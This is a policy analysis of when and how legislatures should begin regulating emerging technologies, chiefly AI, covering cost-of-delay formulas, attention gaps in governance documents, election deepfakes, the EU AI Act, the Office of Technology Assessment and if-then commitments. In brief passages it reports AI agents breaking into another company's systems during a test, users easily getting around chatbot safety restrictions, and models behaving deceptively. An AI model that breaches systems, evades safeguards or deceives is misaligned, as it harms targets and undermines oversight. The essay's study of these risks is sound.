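The rule treats harm as a yearly loss that stops once a regulation takes effect, but some harms happen once and can't be repaired. If a disaster costing D strikes in the year the capability arrives, a year's delay matters only if the capability arrives in year T + 1, so the expected cost of delay becomes h × (1 − h)^T × D. With a 1% yearly chance of arrival, a three-year lead time and K still at $5 million, starting now is worthwhile if D exceeds about $515 million.

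If policymakers multiply a disaster's probability by its cost, almost any probability is enough to justify regulation when the disaster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. The formula is then no longer useful for choosing among dangers, since anyone who can describe a big enough catastrophe can get it onto the agenda. In these cases, committees do better to ask how the event would happen and which step a law could block.

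Waiting can also make regulation less effective. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) gives the example of closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before the disease has spread, when officials know least about it. The start-now rule assumes that the same regulation will work equally well next year. For harms that spread by themselves, L shrinks with every year of delay, so the rule understates the case for starting now.

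With a three-year lead time, the committee needs to know only whether h is above or below about 7%, so disputes over its exact value matter less than they seem to. An expert who thinks h is 10% and another who thinks it is 30% should both want to start. If the experts are split evenly between 5% and 10%, the average expected loss is $5.3 million, which only narrowly justifies starting.

A harder problem is that the firms best placed to estimate the danger may prefer not to investigate it. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that must divide its resources between developing a product and investigating its harms. If the regulator can fine the firm only for proven harms, and otherwise lets the product stay on sale, the firm can only lose by finding a harm, so it doesn't investigate. A committee that relies on industry for its estimate of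 h should expect industry to report few harms.

Regulations can also lock in a bad design, as federal standards that assumed a steering wheel did for driverless cars. Suppose an early regulation has a 20% chance of locking in a design that costs $4 million a year, repeal would take five years, and another year of watching would prevent the mistake. That adds $4 million to the value of waiting. In the example with a 10% chance and a three-year lead time, K rises from 5 to 9, above the 6.9, so the committee should wait. If the regulation expires after two years, it adds only $1.6 million, K is 6.6, and the committee should narrowly prefer to start now. An expiry date is worth having in such a case, though it also gives the industry another chance to defeat the regulation.

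Firms that grow during the delay lobby harder, which is a reason to start earlier. Suppose a one-year wait postpones enforcement by two years because the industry is larger and better organised by then. With h at 5%, the expected loss covers years four and five and comes to $8.2 million, so the committee that would otherwise be right to wait should start now. But when a technology is very new, its promoters are often the only people who understand it, and they have the most influence over the wording of a law. An early law can therefore be largely the industry's work, as with the blockchain bills of 2019.

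### Caps that rise with the evidence

If scaling up a technology is irreversible, a regulator can limit how fast it is scaled up rather than ban it or leave it alone. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) note in *Technology Speed Limits* that people learn about a technology both by using more of it and by letting time pass, but using more is risky because it can't be undone, and waiting delays the benefits. They study an adaptive speed limit, a cap on how far a firm may scale up by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in.

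In one model, a cap on how fast a firm can go provably gives the best guaranteed result when the regulator doesn't know what the firm knows or how much it likes risk. The firm is more willing to take risks than society is, because it gains more from success or suffers less from failure. If it still chooses to go slower than the cap allows, its caution also benefits everyone else, so the regulator has no need to push it. If it wants to go faster, the cap holds it back. The cap also allows time to develop safeguards.

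The proof doesn't cover where to set the cap, who should set it or how to check that firms obey. It also depends on the firm being more willing than society to take risks, which may not hold for a cautious incumbent that is holding back a useful product. California's staged permits for driverless taxis are a rough practical version of this approach.

Koh and Sanguanmoo judge, with hindsight, that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in large AI experiments was premature, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them has taught people a great deal. That judgment relies on later outcomes, so it doesn't settle whether the request was reasonable given what the signatories knew at the time.

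### Precaution and permission

Often nobody can supply even a rough h, and then a legislature needs a default. The precautionary principle and permissionless innovation are rival defaults.

Principle 15 of the *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is the standard statement of precaution. It says that where damage might be serious or irreversible, governments should not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The start-now rule already meets this modest demand, since it can justify work on a danger with a 7% chance of arriving each year.

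Stronger versions of the precautionary principle require anyone who creates a possible risk to prove that their activity is safe, and require regulation even when nobody can show that harm is likely. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, objects that this "leads in no direction at all", because every choice, including doing nothing, creates some risk. For example, a strict reading would require banning nitrites in bacon because they may cause cancer and also keeping them because they help prevent botulism. The objection is sound against the strong versions but has little force against Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which asks only that governments compare measures without waiting for certainty.

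Permissionless innovation, a phrase popularised by the American policy analyst Adam Thierer, is the view that people should be free to try new technologies without asking first, and that government should deal with problems as they appear. One argument for it is that cautious policymakers consider the dangers of new products but overlook the dangers those products remove. A Hoover Institution article cites blood transfusions, MRI scans and car air bags as products with immense benefits and minimal risk. But transfusions spread hepatitis and HIV until blood banks began screening for them, and air bags became universal in American cars because Congress required them. These examples are better evidence for allowing a technology and regulating it than for leaving it alone.

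The stronger argument for waiting to regulate is that some harms show up only in use. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* summarises a study by the economist Joshua Gans, who argues that slowing AI down makes no sense when people can assess the harms, such as lost jobs, only through real deployment. This argument is weaker if people can't undo the deployment. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) concludes instead that society should adopt such technologies gradually while it learns about the risks. In its model, if the damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason for slower adoption.

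Much of the dispute is about whether mistakes can be undone, which varies by product. Figueroa and colleagues think American regulators lost something of value by banning the sweetener cyclamate, but that precaution averted severe harm from thalidomide and from the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. In their model, the power to ban a product without proof helps a regulator make efficient decisions only when the expected harm is large. A legislature might still grant that power when the expected harm is smaller, and accept some worse decisions, because the threat of a ban can give firms a reason to investigate. The analysis covers only products that are hard to modify once the harm is known, such as asbestos and lead paint. They also include social media platforms, which is debatable because a company can change a feed overnight, even if its business depends on keeping the feed as it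 is.

A legislature could decide whether a product needs approval before sale by asking how hard it would be to withdraw. A photo-editing app could go on sale without approval because its maker can switch it off. A building material that will stay in walls for fifty years should have to pass tests first. Promoters will tend to describe their products as easy to withdraw, so legislators should ask who would withdraw them, how long it would take and who would pay.

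Early drafting is compatible with either default, but it can discourage innovation because firms can react to a regulation before it exists. Gans (2024) cites a finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a possible extension of product liability law. Some of the lost implants may have been dangerous, though patent counts can't show how many. Still, a committee that announces work on a dozen technologies at once will probably slow down some that it will never regulate.

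## Where AI governance attention goes, compared with the risks

Before a committee starts work on another AI danger, it should know how much attention that danger already gets. This is better documented for AI than for most emerging technologies, because researchers have sorted hundreds of laws, bills and agency documents by subject and asked experts to rate the dangers. The attention a danger gets doesn't match its rating well. Part of the mismatch looks like neglect, and part comes from how the researchers counted.

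### Federal documents and expert ratings

Working with the MIT research group FutureTech, Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) made the most direct comparison so far in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*. They took 684 US federal documents on AI, dated January 2020 to 20 January 2026, from a Georgetown University archive. These included laws, bills, executive orders and agency guidance. A language model had recorded which of 14 economic sectors and 24 kinds of AI risk each document mentioned, and whether it gave them a few sentences or set out specific measures.

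Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In late 2025, the experts rated each sector's vulnerability to each risk from 1 (not at all vulnerable) to 5 (extremely vulnerable). They answered anonymously over three rounds, a procedure called the Delphi method, so that well-known experts would not sway the others.

Hung and colleagues joined the two sets of data with a measure called attention divergence. It is the gap between how vulnerable experts judge a sector to be and the sector's share of governance documents:

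attention divergence = (rating − 1) ÷ 4 − share

The division puts the rating on a scale from 0 to 1. The share is the proportion of documents on a risk that also mention the sector. For example, 160 of the documents mention fraud, scams and manipulation, and about 32 of those (20%) also mention finance and insurance. Experts rated finance's vulnerability to fraud at 5, which becomes 1.0, so the divergence is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8.

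Finance had the largest gap between risk and attention of any sector. Experts gave it a median rating of 5 on 17 of the 24 risks, but few of the 684 documents mention it.

| Sector | Documents that mention it | Documents with specific measures for it |
|---|---|---|
| National security | 415 | 282 |
| Public administration | 392 | 269 |
| Scientific services | 392 | 161 |
| Information | 310 | 139 |
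| Health care and social assistance | 170 | 67 |
| Finance and insurance | 93 | 36 |

To get a single score for each sector, the researchers square its 24 gaps, average them and take the square root. This gives extra weight to large gaps. If there were only two risks, a sector with gaps of 0.8 and 0 would score 0.57, and one with gaps of 0.4 and 0.4 would score 0.40. Squaring also removes minus signs, so a sector that gets more attention than its rating implies could score as badly as a neglected one.

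A second version of the score also accounts for how detailed the documents are. It replaces the share with the square root of share × depth, where depth is 0.1 plus 0.9 times the fraction of documents that set out specific measures. If documents on fraud in finance are as detailed as finance documents generally (39% set out specific measures), depth is 0.45, coverage is √(0.2 × 0.45) = 0.30, and the gap shrinks from 0.8 to 0.7. Finance and health care have the two largest gaps in this version.

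Attention is just as uneven across the risks. Almost half the documents (332) mention the security of AI systems. Only 38 mention environmental harm, two of them in detail. Sixteen mention the devaluation of human work, none in detail.

Nine documents mention the risks of AI agents interacting with one another, and only one covers them in detail. Yet experts rated several sectors highly vulnerable to these risks. The risks became much more concrete in July 2026, when hundreds of AI agents in a test took part in breaking into another company's systems.

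### Why a gap may not be neglect

The Georgetown archive leaves out general laws that apply to AI without naming it. Federal wire fraud law, for example, applies whether a scammer fakes a grandson's voice with AI or does an impression. This omission probably distorts the scores for finance and health care most, because they are among the most heavily regulated sectors in the country. The researchers acknowledge this and present the gaps as places to investigate, not as proof that regulation is missing.

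The best remedy for a gap may not show up in the score either. American law generally makes a bank refund money that a thief takes from an account, but not money that a scammer tricks the customer into sending. Since October 2024, Britain has required payment firms to refund most victims of such scams, up to £85,000. A similar American law would probably do more about AI voice scams than another bill listing the dangers of AI, but it wouldn't need to mention AI, so finance's score would stay the same.

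The count also weights every document equally, so a bill that nobody voted on counts as much as a major executive order. Hung and colleagues also worry about delay, noting that several measures took more than a year to get from proposal to enactment, and the slowest took 664 days. But the two slowest measures don't show how long a rule against a serious harm would take, because the slowest concerned a National Weather Service fellowship in hydrology and the next set up an AI training course for government buyers.

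The formula makes most gaps positive. A middling rating of 3 becomes 0.5, so a sector with that rating has a positive gap if it appears in fewer than half the documents on a risk. The formula also produces larger gaps when laws are focused. Suppose Congress's only laws on AI fraud were 14 short ones, each written for a different sector. Each sector would appear in 7% of the laws, and a sector rated 5 would have a gap of 0.93. If Congress instead passed one vague law that listed all 14 sectors, no sector would have a positive gap.

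Expert ratings are opinions, and they cluster at the top of the scale. Finance scored 5 on 17 risks, so the ratings can't show which of those risks deserves a hearing first. They also cover how exposed a sector is, but not how much a federal law could help it.

The labels are another weak point. The project chose its language model after comparing several models with human reviewers on only six documents. An appendix also swaps the definitions of fraud and cyberattacks. This is probably a slip in the table, but if the model used the swapped definitions, the 20% in the worked example belongs to cyberattacks.

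The finding about interacting agents is more reliable than the finding about finance. It depends less on the formula, because nine documents out of 684 is very few by any measure. Also, no large body of older law deals with AI agents that bargain with, copy or mislead each other. A committee that doubts the model's labels can have someone read all nine documents in an afternoon.

Researchers neglect some risks more than governments do. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025. They found more than 2,000 on AI safety in some form, but only ten on threats to thinking and mental health, such as lost skills and addiction to chatbots. By comparison, 82 of the 684 federal documents (12%) mention people relying too heavily on AI. A keyword search will miss papers that use other words, but it would have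 to miss hundreds to close this gap. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest several reasons for the neglect, including that companies work on the risks that existing law covers and that researchers prefer problems they can easily detect in text.

### AI and work in 33 parliaments

Parliamentary speeches are another measure of attention to AI. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches from 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. They searched for terms related to AI and automation in many languages, then used a language model to pick out speeches that connected AI with work. The model agreed with the lead human coder about relevance on 98% of the main set of 538 speeches, and with a second coder on 86% of 190 deliberately difficult ones.

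The share of speeches that were about AI rose from 1.06% in 2023 to 1.70% in early 2026, and the share of those that dealt with work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Speeches on AI and work therefore tripled as a share of all speeches, from about 0.19% to 0.57%. The subject was still marginal three years after ChatGPT appeared, at a time when some politicians were predicting enormous job losses. In October 2025, for example, the US senator Bernie Sanders released a report warning that AI and automation could eliminate nearly 100 million American jobs within ten years.

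Chueri and Törnberg also recorded what speakers wanted governments to do.

| Response | Examples | Share of responses mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| Enablement and investment | Support for firms, infrastructure, national AI strategies | 55.2% |
| Regulation and restriction | Workplace safeguards, limits on surveillance, taxes on robots | 21.8% |
| Training | Retraining, lifelong learning | 20.6% |
| Compensation | Unemployment insurance, shorter working hours, basic income | 2.3% |

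More than half of the attention was therefore promotional. Parties of the right and centre, including the radical right, presented AI as an opportunity in 80 to 86% of the speeches where they took a clear view. The radical left presented it as a threat in about nine out of ten such speeches. Workers whose jobs are at risk from automation are more likely to vote for radical-right parties, but those parties have not taken up the issue for them. Parties in government were more positive about AI than parties in opposition, even after the researchers allowed for ideology.

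There are two possible defences of the 2.3% for compensation. One is that unemployment insurance already pays people whatever the cause of their dismissal, so a member of parliament who thinks it adequate has no reason to make a speech about it. The other, from Chueri and Törnberg, is that there may not yet be enough people who have lost work because of AI to form a political constituency. The second defence is less reassuring, because it means that parliaments will discuss support only after many people have lost their jobs. Changing a benefit system takes years, so a committee could reasonably spend a few staff-months now finding out whether existing benefits would cope with sudden losses in office work.

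The figures show that parliaments have discussed how to speed up AI adoption far more often than what to do if it goes badly for workers. They aren't enough to tell whether 0.57% is too little, because parliaments also need time for health, war and taxes, and a speech about unemployment or wages may do more for workers affected by AI than one that mentions AI.

### State committees and the research literature

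Much of the early work on AI governance in the United States has happened in the states, which often begin by setting up a committee. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) found that 31 states had formed one and 18 had published a report. It compared the risks in those reports with the AI Risk Repository, a collection of 65 papers and other documents that classify AI risks.

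| Risk | Share of research documents | Share of state reports |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with people's | 48% | 0% |
| Loss of human agency | 33% | 5% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |

With only 18 reports, chance could account for some of these differences. Migineishvili and colleagues used a lenient statistical cut-off that about one comparison in five would pass by luck, so luck alone could produce four or five differences across 24 risks, and the study flags five. If states cared about transparency as much as researchers do, there would be about a one in ten chance that at least half of the 18 reports mentioned it. Chance is very unlikely to explain why no report mentions AI pursuing its own goals. If each report had a 48% chance of mentioning that risk,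 the odds against all 18 leaving it out would be more than 100,000 to 1.

It was partly reasonable for the committees to leave out the risk that AI models might act against instructions. Most of them reported in 2023 or 2024, and many had the job of advising on how state agencies should use AI. A state can do a lot about a biased system for screening benefit claims and much less about the goals of a model that a company trains elsewhere. The research documents were also chosen because they list AI risks, so they were bound to mention more of them than general committee reports. But some states do regulate AI developers. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the safety of the most powerful models, and the published committee reports would have given their legislators little help with this risk.

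The state reports also discussed benefits more fully than risks. The researchers scored each report from 0 to 2 on how seriously it treated each subject. For government services, the benefits received 83% of the possible points and the risks 58%. For agriculture, no report mentioned a risk. The choice of advisers may have contributed. New Jersey's committee heard from 35 outsiders, including 19 from industry, 11 from universities and 3 from civic groups, a mix similar to the one at the Senate's AI hearings.

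### Election deepfakes

Counts of documents and speeches can't show whether policymakers directed their attention well. Election deepfakes are easier to assess because there was a prediction with a date, a response from legislators and some record of what followed.

Texas and California passed the first laws against political deepfakes in 2019. Only five states had such a law at the end of 2023, but about 20 did by the November 2024 presidential election, and about 28 by the end of 2025. Some of the laws ban deceptive recordings of candidates for a period before a vote, while others require a label. In 2025 a federal judge struck down two of California's newer laws, one of them on free-speech grounds. Congress has passed no law on the subject, and the use of AI in political ads was still unregulated at the federal level in October, according to *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms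 campaign* (Leal, 2026).

Deepfakes and invented evidence of fraud didn't flood the public in 2024, although, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), commentators had expected them to in the "first AI election". The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan reviewed 78 cases of AI use in elections worldwide that year and judged that half involved no intent to deceive. They argued that people could have made material similar to the deceptive half cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election, political and social misinformation that its fact-checkers rated during the year's main elections.

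The best-known American case was a robocall in January 2024, in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged Democrats in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. Regulators dealt with it without a deepfake law. The Federal Communications Commission ruled within weeks that a 1991 law on robocalls covered AI voices, and it later fined the consultant responsible $6 million for disguising the number the calls came from.

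*Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election* (2025) reports that faked images circulated on several platforms during Canada's April 2025 federal election, but they came mostly from accounts with few followers and did not substantially shape what people paid attention to online. Some images the researchers counted as non-political deepfakes were only edited logos. They concluded that the danger lies more in a few targeted fakes that look like real evidence than in the number of fakes.

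AI advertising then arrived in the 2026 midterms. When the Wesleyan Media Project first reported on it in May, it had found only 33 ads made or altered with AI, 20 of which had appeared since the start of April (*Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*). By 4 September it had found at least 164, with just under $80 million behind them (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). In October, Rogelberg (2026) put the total at $137 million (*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*). After the vote, Deck (2026) reported a final figure of $187 million from the journalism institute Poynter (*Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). That was more than 3,000 times the amount in the 2024 cycle, which implies that campaigns spent about $60,000 on identifiable AI ads in 2024. Republican-affiliated groups were behind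 90% of the 2026 ads.

These totals include every ad that used AI to make or improve its pictures, so they are much larger than spending on deceptive ads. A cartoonish AI image of an opponent counts, and so does a realistic video of the opponent saying something they never said. The totals also leave out ads whose use of AI nobody noticed.

### Did the laws do anything?

If deepfakes did little harm in the 2024 elections, the laws against them may have been a waste of effort or may have deterred people from making them, or researchers may have failed to measure the harm. The evidence can rule out parts of each explanation.

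State laws are a poor explanation for how little campaigns spent on AI ads in 2024. About 30 states had no law restricting such ads, and campaigns spent almost nothing on them there either. The technology was still awkward and expensive to use well, and many campaigns probably feared embarrassment.

By 2026 far more states had laws and campaigns spent $187 million, so the laws clearly did not deter the use of AI in general. Most were not meant to, since a law that requires a label allows any ad that carries one. The test of such a law is whether ads in that state had labels. Rogelberg reports that more than 70% of AI campaign videos had none, and Franz and Ridout (2026), in *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the missing labels to the patchwork of state laws. But that figure covers both states that require labels and states that don't. Comparing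 the two groups would show whether the laws worked, and it needs only a list of ads, the states where they ran and the rules in force.

The measured share of labelled ads also depends on how researchers find the ads. In May the Wesleyan group found labels on 48% of its 33 ads, compared with the October figure of under 30%. But one of its methods was to search for ads with an AI label, which overrepresents labelled ads. The fall therefore doesn't show that campaigns became less honest.

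The ads' effect on votes is harder to measure. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) describes Republican strategists drawing lessons after heavy losses. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year, won a Senate seat in Texas. These results are weak evidence that the ads failed, because Republicans lost ground nationwide in races with and without them, and Talarico might have won by more without the deepfakes.

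Only a very large experiment could separate these possibilities. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of half a percentage point in a race split about evenly, researchers would need to show a deepfake ad to around 157,000 voters and compare them with as many who hadn't seen it. A shift of that size could decide a close election, but no study so far could have detected it. A finding of "no detectable effect" is therefore good evidence against the flood that commentators predicted, but only weak evidence against a small effect in a close race.

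Some harms wouldn't show up in votes. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reports experts' concern that voters will begin to doubt genuine footage. A candidate caught on video taking a bribe could then dismiss the video as AI-generated, which researchers call the liar's dividend. Laws against deepfakes do little about this. Labels might even do harm where most AI ads lack them, because voters who get used to labels may take an unlabelled fake as real.

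The effort looks justified for most states, if only because a law of a page or two takes little time. Legislators who passed one in 2023 or 2024 expected the problem about one election too early, but they had a law in place before spending on AI ads took off. The stronger complaint is that most of these laws address fake recordings of candidates, which leaves out persuasion by chatbots, a method that experiments have found effective.

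Other governments took longer to make rules binding. India asked platforms in March 2024 to label AI-generated content, and in May its election commission told parties to remove deepfakes within three hours of learning about them. Neither request had the force of law during that year's general election, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). India's binding rules on prominent labels and permanent markers took effect in February 2026. The European Commission proposed a duty to disclose deepfakes in April 2021, but it did not apply until 2 August 2026, after the 2024 European Parliament elections.

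### How the EU AI Act acquired rules for general-purpose models

That disclosure duty is a small part of the EU AI Act. Legislators corrected the Act's focus partway through drafting. The Commission's 2021 draft sorted AI by use. It banned a few uses, such as social scoring by public authorities, and set strict requirements for high-risk ones, such as software that ranks job applicants. It had no specific rules for general-purpose models, which have no single use to classify because they can write a poem, a program or a medical summary.

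The Commission had some reason to plan for general-purpose models, since OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model of this kind, in June 2020, ten months before the proposal. But few members of the public had used such a model, and the harms on record, such as bias in hiring software, came from systems built for one purpose, so regulating by use was a sensible response. However, a company that built a general model for others to adapt might have had no duties under the proposal, even if every product built on it inherited the same fault.

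Legislators began to fill the gap before the public noticed it. In November 2021, a year before ChatGPT, the Slovenian presidency of the Council of the EU, where national governments negotiate, wrote a draft that mentioned general-purpose systems, mainly to say that the Act would not cover them automatically. The Council's agreed position of December 2022 extended some of the high-risk requirements to them. In June 2023, the European Parliament went further and proposed specific duties for their developers. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for these systems, partly to protect young European companies, and nearly blocked an agreement.

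In December 2023, negotiators agreed on rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act. Every developer of such a model must document how it works, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy on copyright. Developers of models that pose "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, reduce those dangers and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. That threshold will become outdated as developers find ways to improve models without longer training, but the Commission can change it without a new law.

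The duties began in August 2025. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The process took five years and three months. A law started from scratch after ChatGPT's release would have become enforceable in 2028 if it had taken as long. The EU saved well over a year because it was already negotiating a bill when the policy window opened, even though that bill had been written for other kinds of AI.

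Negotiators worked out much of the new regime within months, under pressure from companies and governments that disagreed about whether it should exist, and in their haste they left many details to a code of practice. Because officials had started by regulating uses of AI, they spent their first years on rules for systems that figured less in the public debate than the ones they had left out. Those rules may still prove more valuable than the new regime to job applicants and borrowers, who encounter the older systems every day.

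Four months of enforcement powers is too short a time to judge the Act's effects. If the Commission has fined nobody by 2028, the same three explanations will be possible: the companies complied, the rules were unnecessary, or officials never found the violations. Outsiders will be able to tell these apart only if the Commission publishes how many models it examined, what it found and what companies changed as a result. The Commission could easily start this record in 2026 but could not reconstruct it later, since companies have little reason to remember what they would have released without the law.

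## Tools for deciding what deserves attention

The start-now rule needs estimates of how likely a harmful capability is to arrive each year, how much loss a regulation would prevent, how long the regulation would take, and what a year's wait is worth. Committees rarely have these figures, and the people who offer them often want something in return. Governments have tried to get better estimates by hiring their own engineers, agreeing on warning signs in advance, running forecasting contests and making companies report what goes wrong.

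### Standing technical staff

In 1963 Representative George Miller, who chaired the House science committee, complained that Congress had to take a great deal on faith when the executive branch asked for money for science. A senator added that committees often relied on testimony from the scientists who would spend the money. Nine years later Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to help it identify the good and bad effects of new technologies early.

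OTA's staff and contractors gathered evidence, consulted experts and interest groups, and set out options without recommending one. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw the work. *The Office of Technology Assessment* (Congressional Research Service, 2020) counts about 750 reports, papers and other products over OTA's lifetime. In 1995 the office had 190 employees and a budget of $21.97 million, according to the American Institute of Physics.

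OTA's admirers credit it with large savings. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* credits an OTA study of the Social Security Administration's computers with saving $368 million, nearly 17 times OTA's 1995 budget. It also credits OTA's warnings about the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, a federal effort to replace imported oil, with saving at least $60 billion. The second claim is much weaker, because oil prices were falling when Congress closed the corporation, and Congress might have closed it without OTA's warnings.

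Critics complained most often that OTA was slow. Its reports could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, said they often came well after decisions had been made. An 18-month study takes too long to inform the response to a scandal that leaves the news in two weeks, but it can be ready in time for the next one.

OTA also made enemies when one of its studies cast doubt on President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA of political bias. Three reviewers chosen by OTA's director supported the study, but Heritage considered them unsympathetic to missile defence too. The United States never built the shield Reagan described, but many Republicans continued to regard OTA as partisan.

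When Republicans took control of Congress in 1995, their leaders wanted to cut $200 million from Congress's own $2.4 billion budget. Closing the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) supplied about a ninth of the cut. The Foundation for American Innovation thinks the main motive was to gain the moral authority for deeper cuts elsewhere. Senator Connie Mack and other opponents argued that existing agencies could do OTA's work. John Gibbons, OTA's former director, explained its weakness differently, saying "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one" in a press account that *Technology Assessment and the Work of Congress* reproduces.

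Other agencies did not fully take over the work of the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), although some people had argued that they could. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, published 16 technology assessments between 2002 and April 2020, fewer than one a year. OTA had averaged more than 30 products a year, although many were short papers. The GAO had capable staff, but Congress gave it little money for this work until 2019, when it planned to expand its technology team from 49 people to as many as 140. Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it and reappointing its boards. The House approved $6 million for this in 2019, but the final budget did not include the money.

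The nearest equivalents for AI are government bodies that test models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A British team showed in 2024 how easily users could get around the safety restrictions on leading chatbots. A committee can learn from test results like these what a model can do, but not which of several laws would help. Both bodies belong to the executive branch, so a member of Congress who wants independent advice has much the same problem Miller had in 1963.

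Sarma and colleagues consider the testing effort fragmented and too short of resources to match the pace of AI development. Leading tests often stop being informative within two years of release because models score near the maximum. A legislature that hires technical staff should therefore expect to pay for new tests continually. It could also avoid OTA's worst weakness, slowness, by asking for a short memo within weeks of a request and a longer study afterwards.

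### Matching the response to the stage

Pelaez recommends stricter regulation as a technology moves through stages of readiness. These stages, which earlier helped to judge advice on self-driving cars, are a useful check on a committee that wants to write detailed rules for a laboratory prototype.

Waiting for deployment before drafting a law works poorly when a technology can move from testing to mass use faster than a legislature can act. American factories took two to four decades to become much more productive after they began adopting electricity, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. New York's governor signed a law on advanced AI in December 2025, but it takes effect in January 2027. Driverless taxis gave legislators more time because a company needs cars, depots and permits to enter each new city.

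Harm can also come before deployment. In July 2026, AI agents broke into another company's systems during a test, a stage at which Pelaez's framework would not yet call for full-scale regulation.

Sarma and colleagues link different policies to different events. A model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, before anyone can buy it, because someone might steal it or its developer might misuse it. Safety and security measures should therefore respond to demonstrated capability. The test should also cover whether the capability would change anything outside the laboratory, since an attacker may still need equipment, materials and skill.

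They would base help for workers on measured effects, such as lost jobs and falling wages, because these usually appear more slowly. They argue that support for research and infrastructure should continue regardless of forecasts, since stopping and restarting it is costly.

Benefit systems take years to change, so Sarma and colleagues want governments to prepare them before the jobs disappear. A legislature could design an emergency unemployment benefit now and start paying it only if office employment fell by an agreed amount.

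### If-then commitments

An if-then commitment specifies in advance how to respond if a technology gains a particular ability. Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) gives the example of an AI model that could guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction. The developer of such a model must be able to stop users from getting that help and thieves from taking the model, or must delay releasing it. People who think the ability is imminent and people who think it will never arrive can both accept this commitment, because it requires little of developers unless the ability appears.

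It is hard to tell whether an AI model has crossed the threshold of helping novices make a biological weapon. An ideal experiment would compare how often novices succeed in making one in a laboratory with and without the model. Nobody can safely run that experiment, so researchers use harmless substitutes, such as a germ that does not infect people but is just as difficult to work with. More often they give the model a quick test of biology questions. A low score is good evidence that the model is far from the threshold, but a high score is much weaker evidence that the model has crossed it, because answering questions is easier than coaching someone through months of laboratory work. Developers can allow for this uncertainty by acting at an earlier warning level.

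Anthropic adopted such a policy in September 2023. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that followed with similar frameworks. In May 2025, Anthropic's policy led it to activate stricter safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, including filters that block dangerous requests and answers.

Anthropic (2026) reported that its capability thresholds were "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had also hoped that evidence of a crossed threshold would persuade governments to act, but it found that federal policy had moved towards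 competitiveness instead.

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause development if it could not keep risks acceptably low, saying that a developer that paused alone would fall behind less careful ones. Williams and Freund add that the company had a reason not to declare a threshold crossed, because the consequences would be expensive. They largely accept Anthropic's justification, but note that it still sets its own goals and judges its own progress. Anthropic lists four versions of the policy between 24 February and 26 May 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology changes so quickly, but legislators cannot rely much on a commitment that the company can rewrite within weeks.

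Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as automatic "trip wires". AI systems have passed professional examinations and reached top scores on tests designed to last for years, but policy did not change dramatically afterwards. A forum post, *Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, argues that companies should honour the promises they would have made in 2020, such as pausing if a model behaved deceptively, because models have now behaved this way or come close. But the author chose those triggers in hindsight, and someone writing in 2020 might have chosen others.

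A trigger is more likely to work if the response is cheap. Suppose a year's delay in regulating a real harm costs $20 million, and acting on a false alarm wastes $1 million of drafting. Acting is worthwhile if the trigger is right more than about one time in twenty. If the response is instead an enforced rule that costs firms $100 million when the alarm is false, the trigger must be right more than five times in six. The biology tests are far less reliable than that, but they may be good enough to justify holding a hearing or drafting a rule. A cheap response also gives a company less reason to deny that its model has crossed the line, though an outside tester should still decide whether it has.

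### Computing power and revenue as stand-ins

Because AI capabilities are hard to measure, laws use thresholds based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is 10²⁵ calculations, while California and New York apply their laws on advanced AI to models above 10²⁶. Developers can estimate this number before training begins, which allows regulators to prepare. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that none of the governments using such thresholds has an independent technical way to check the figures companies report.

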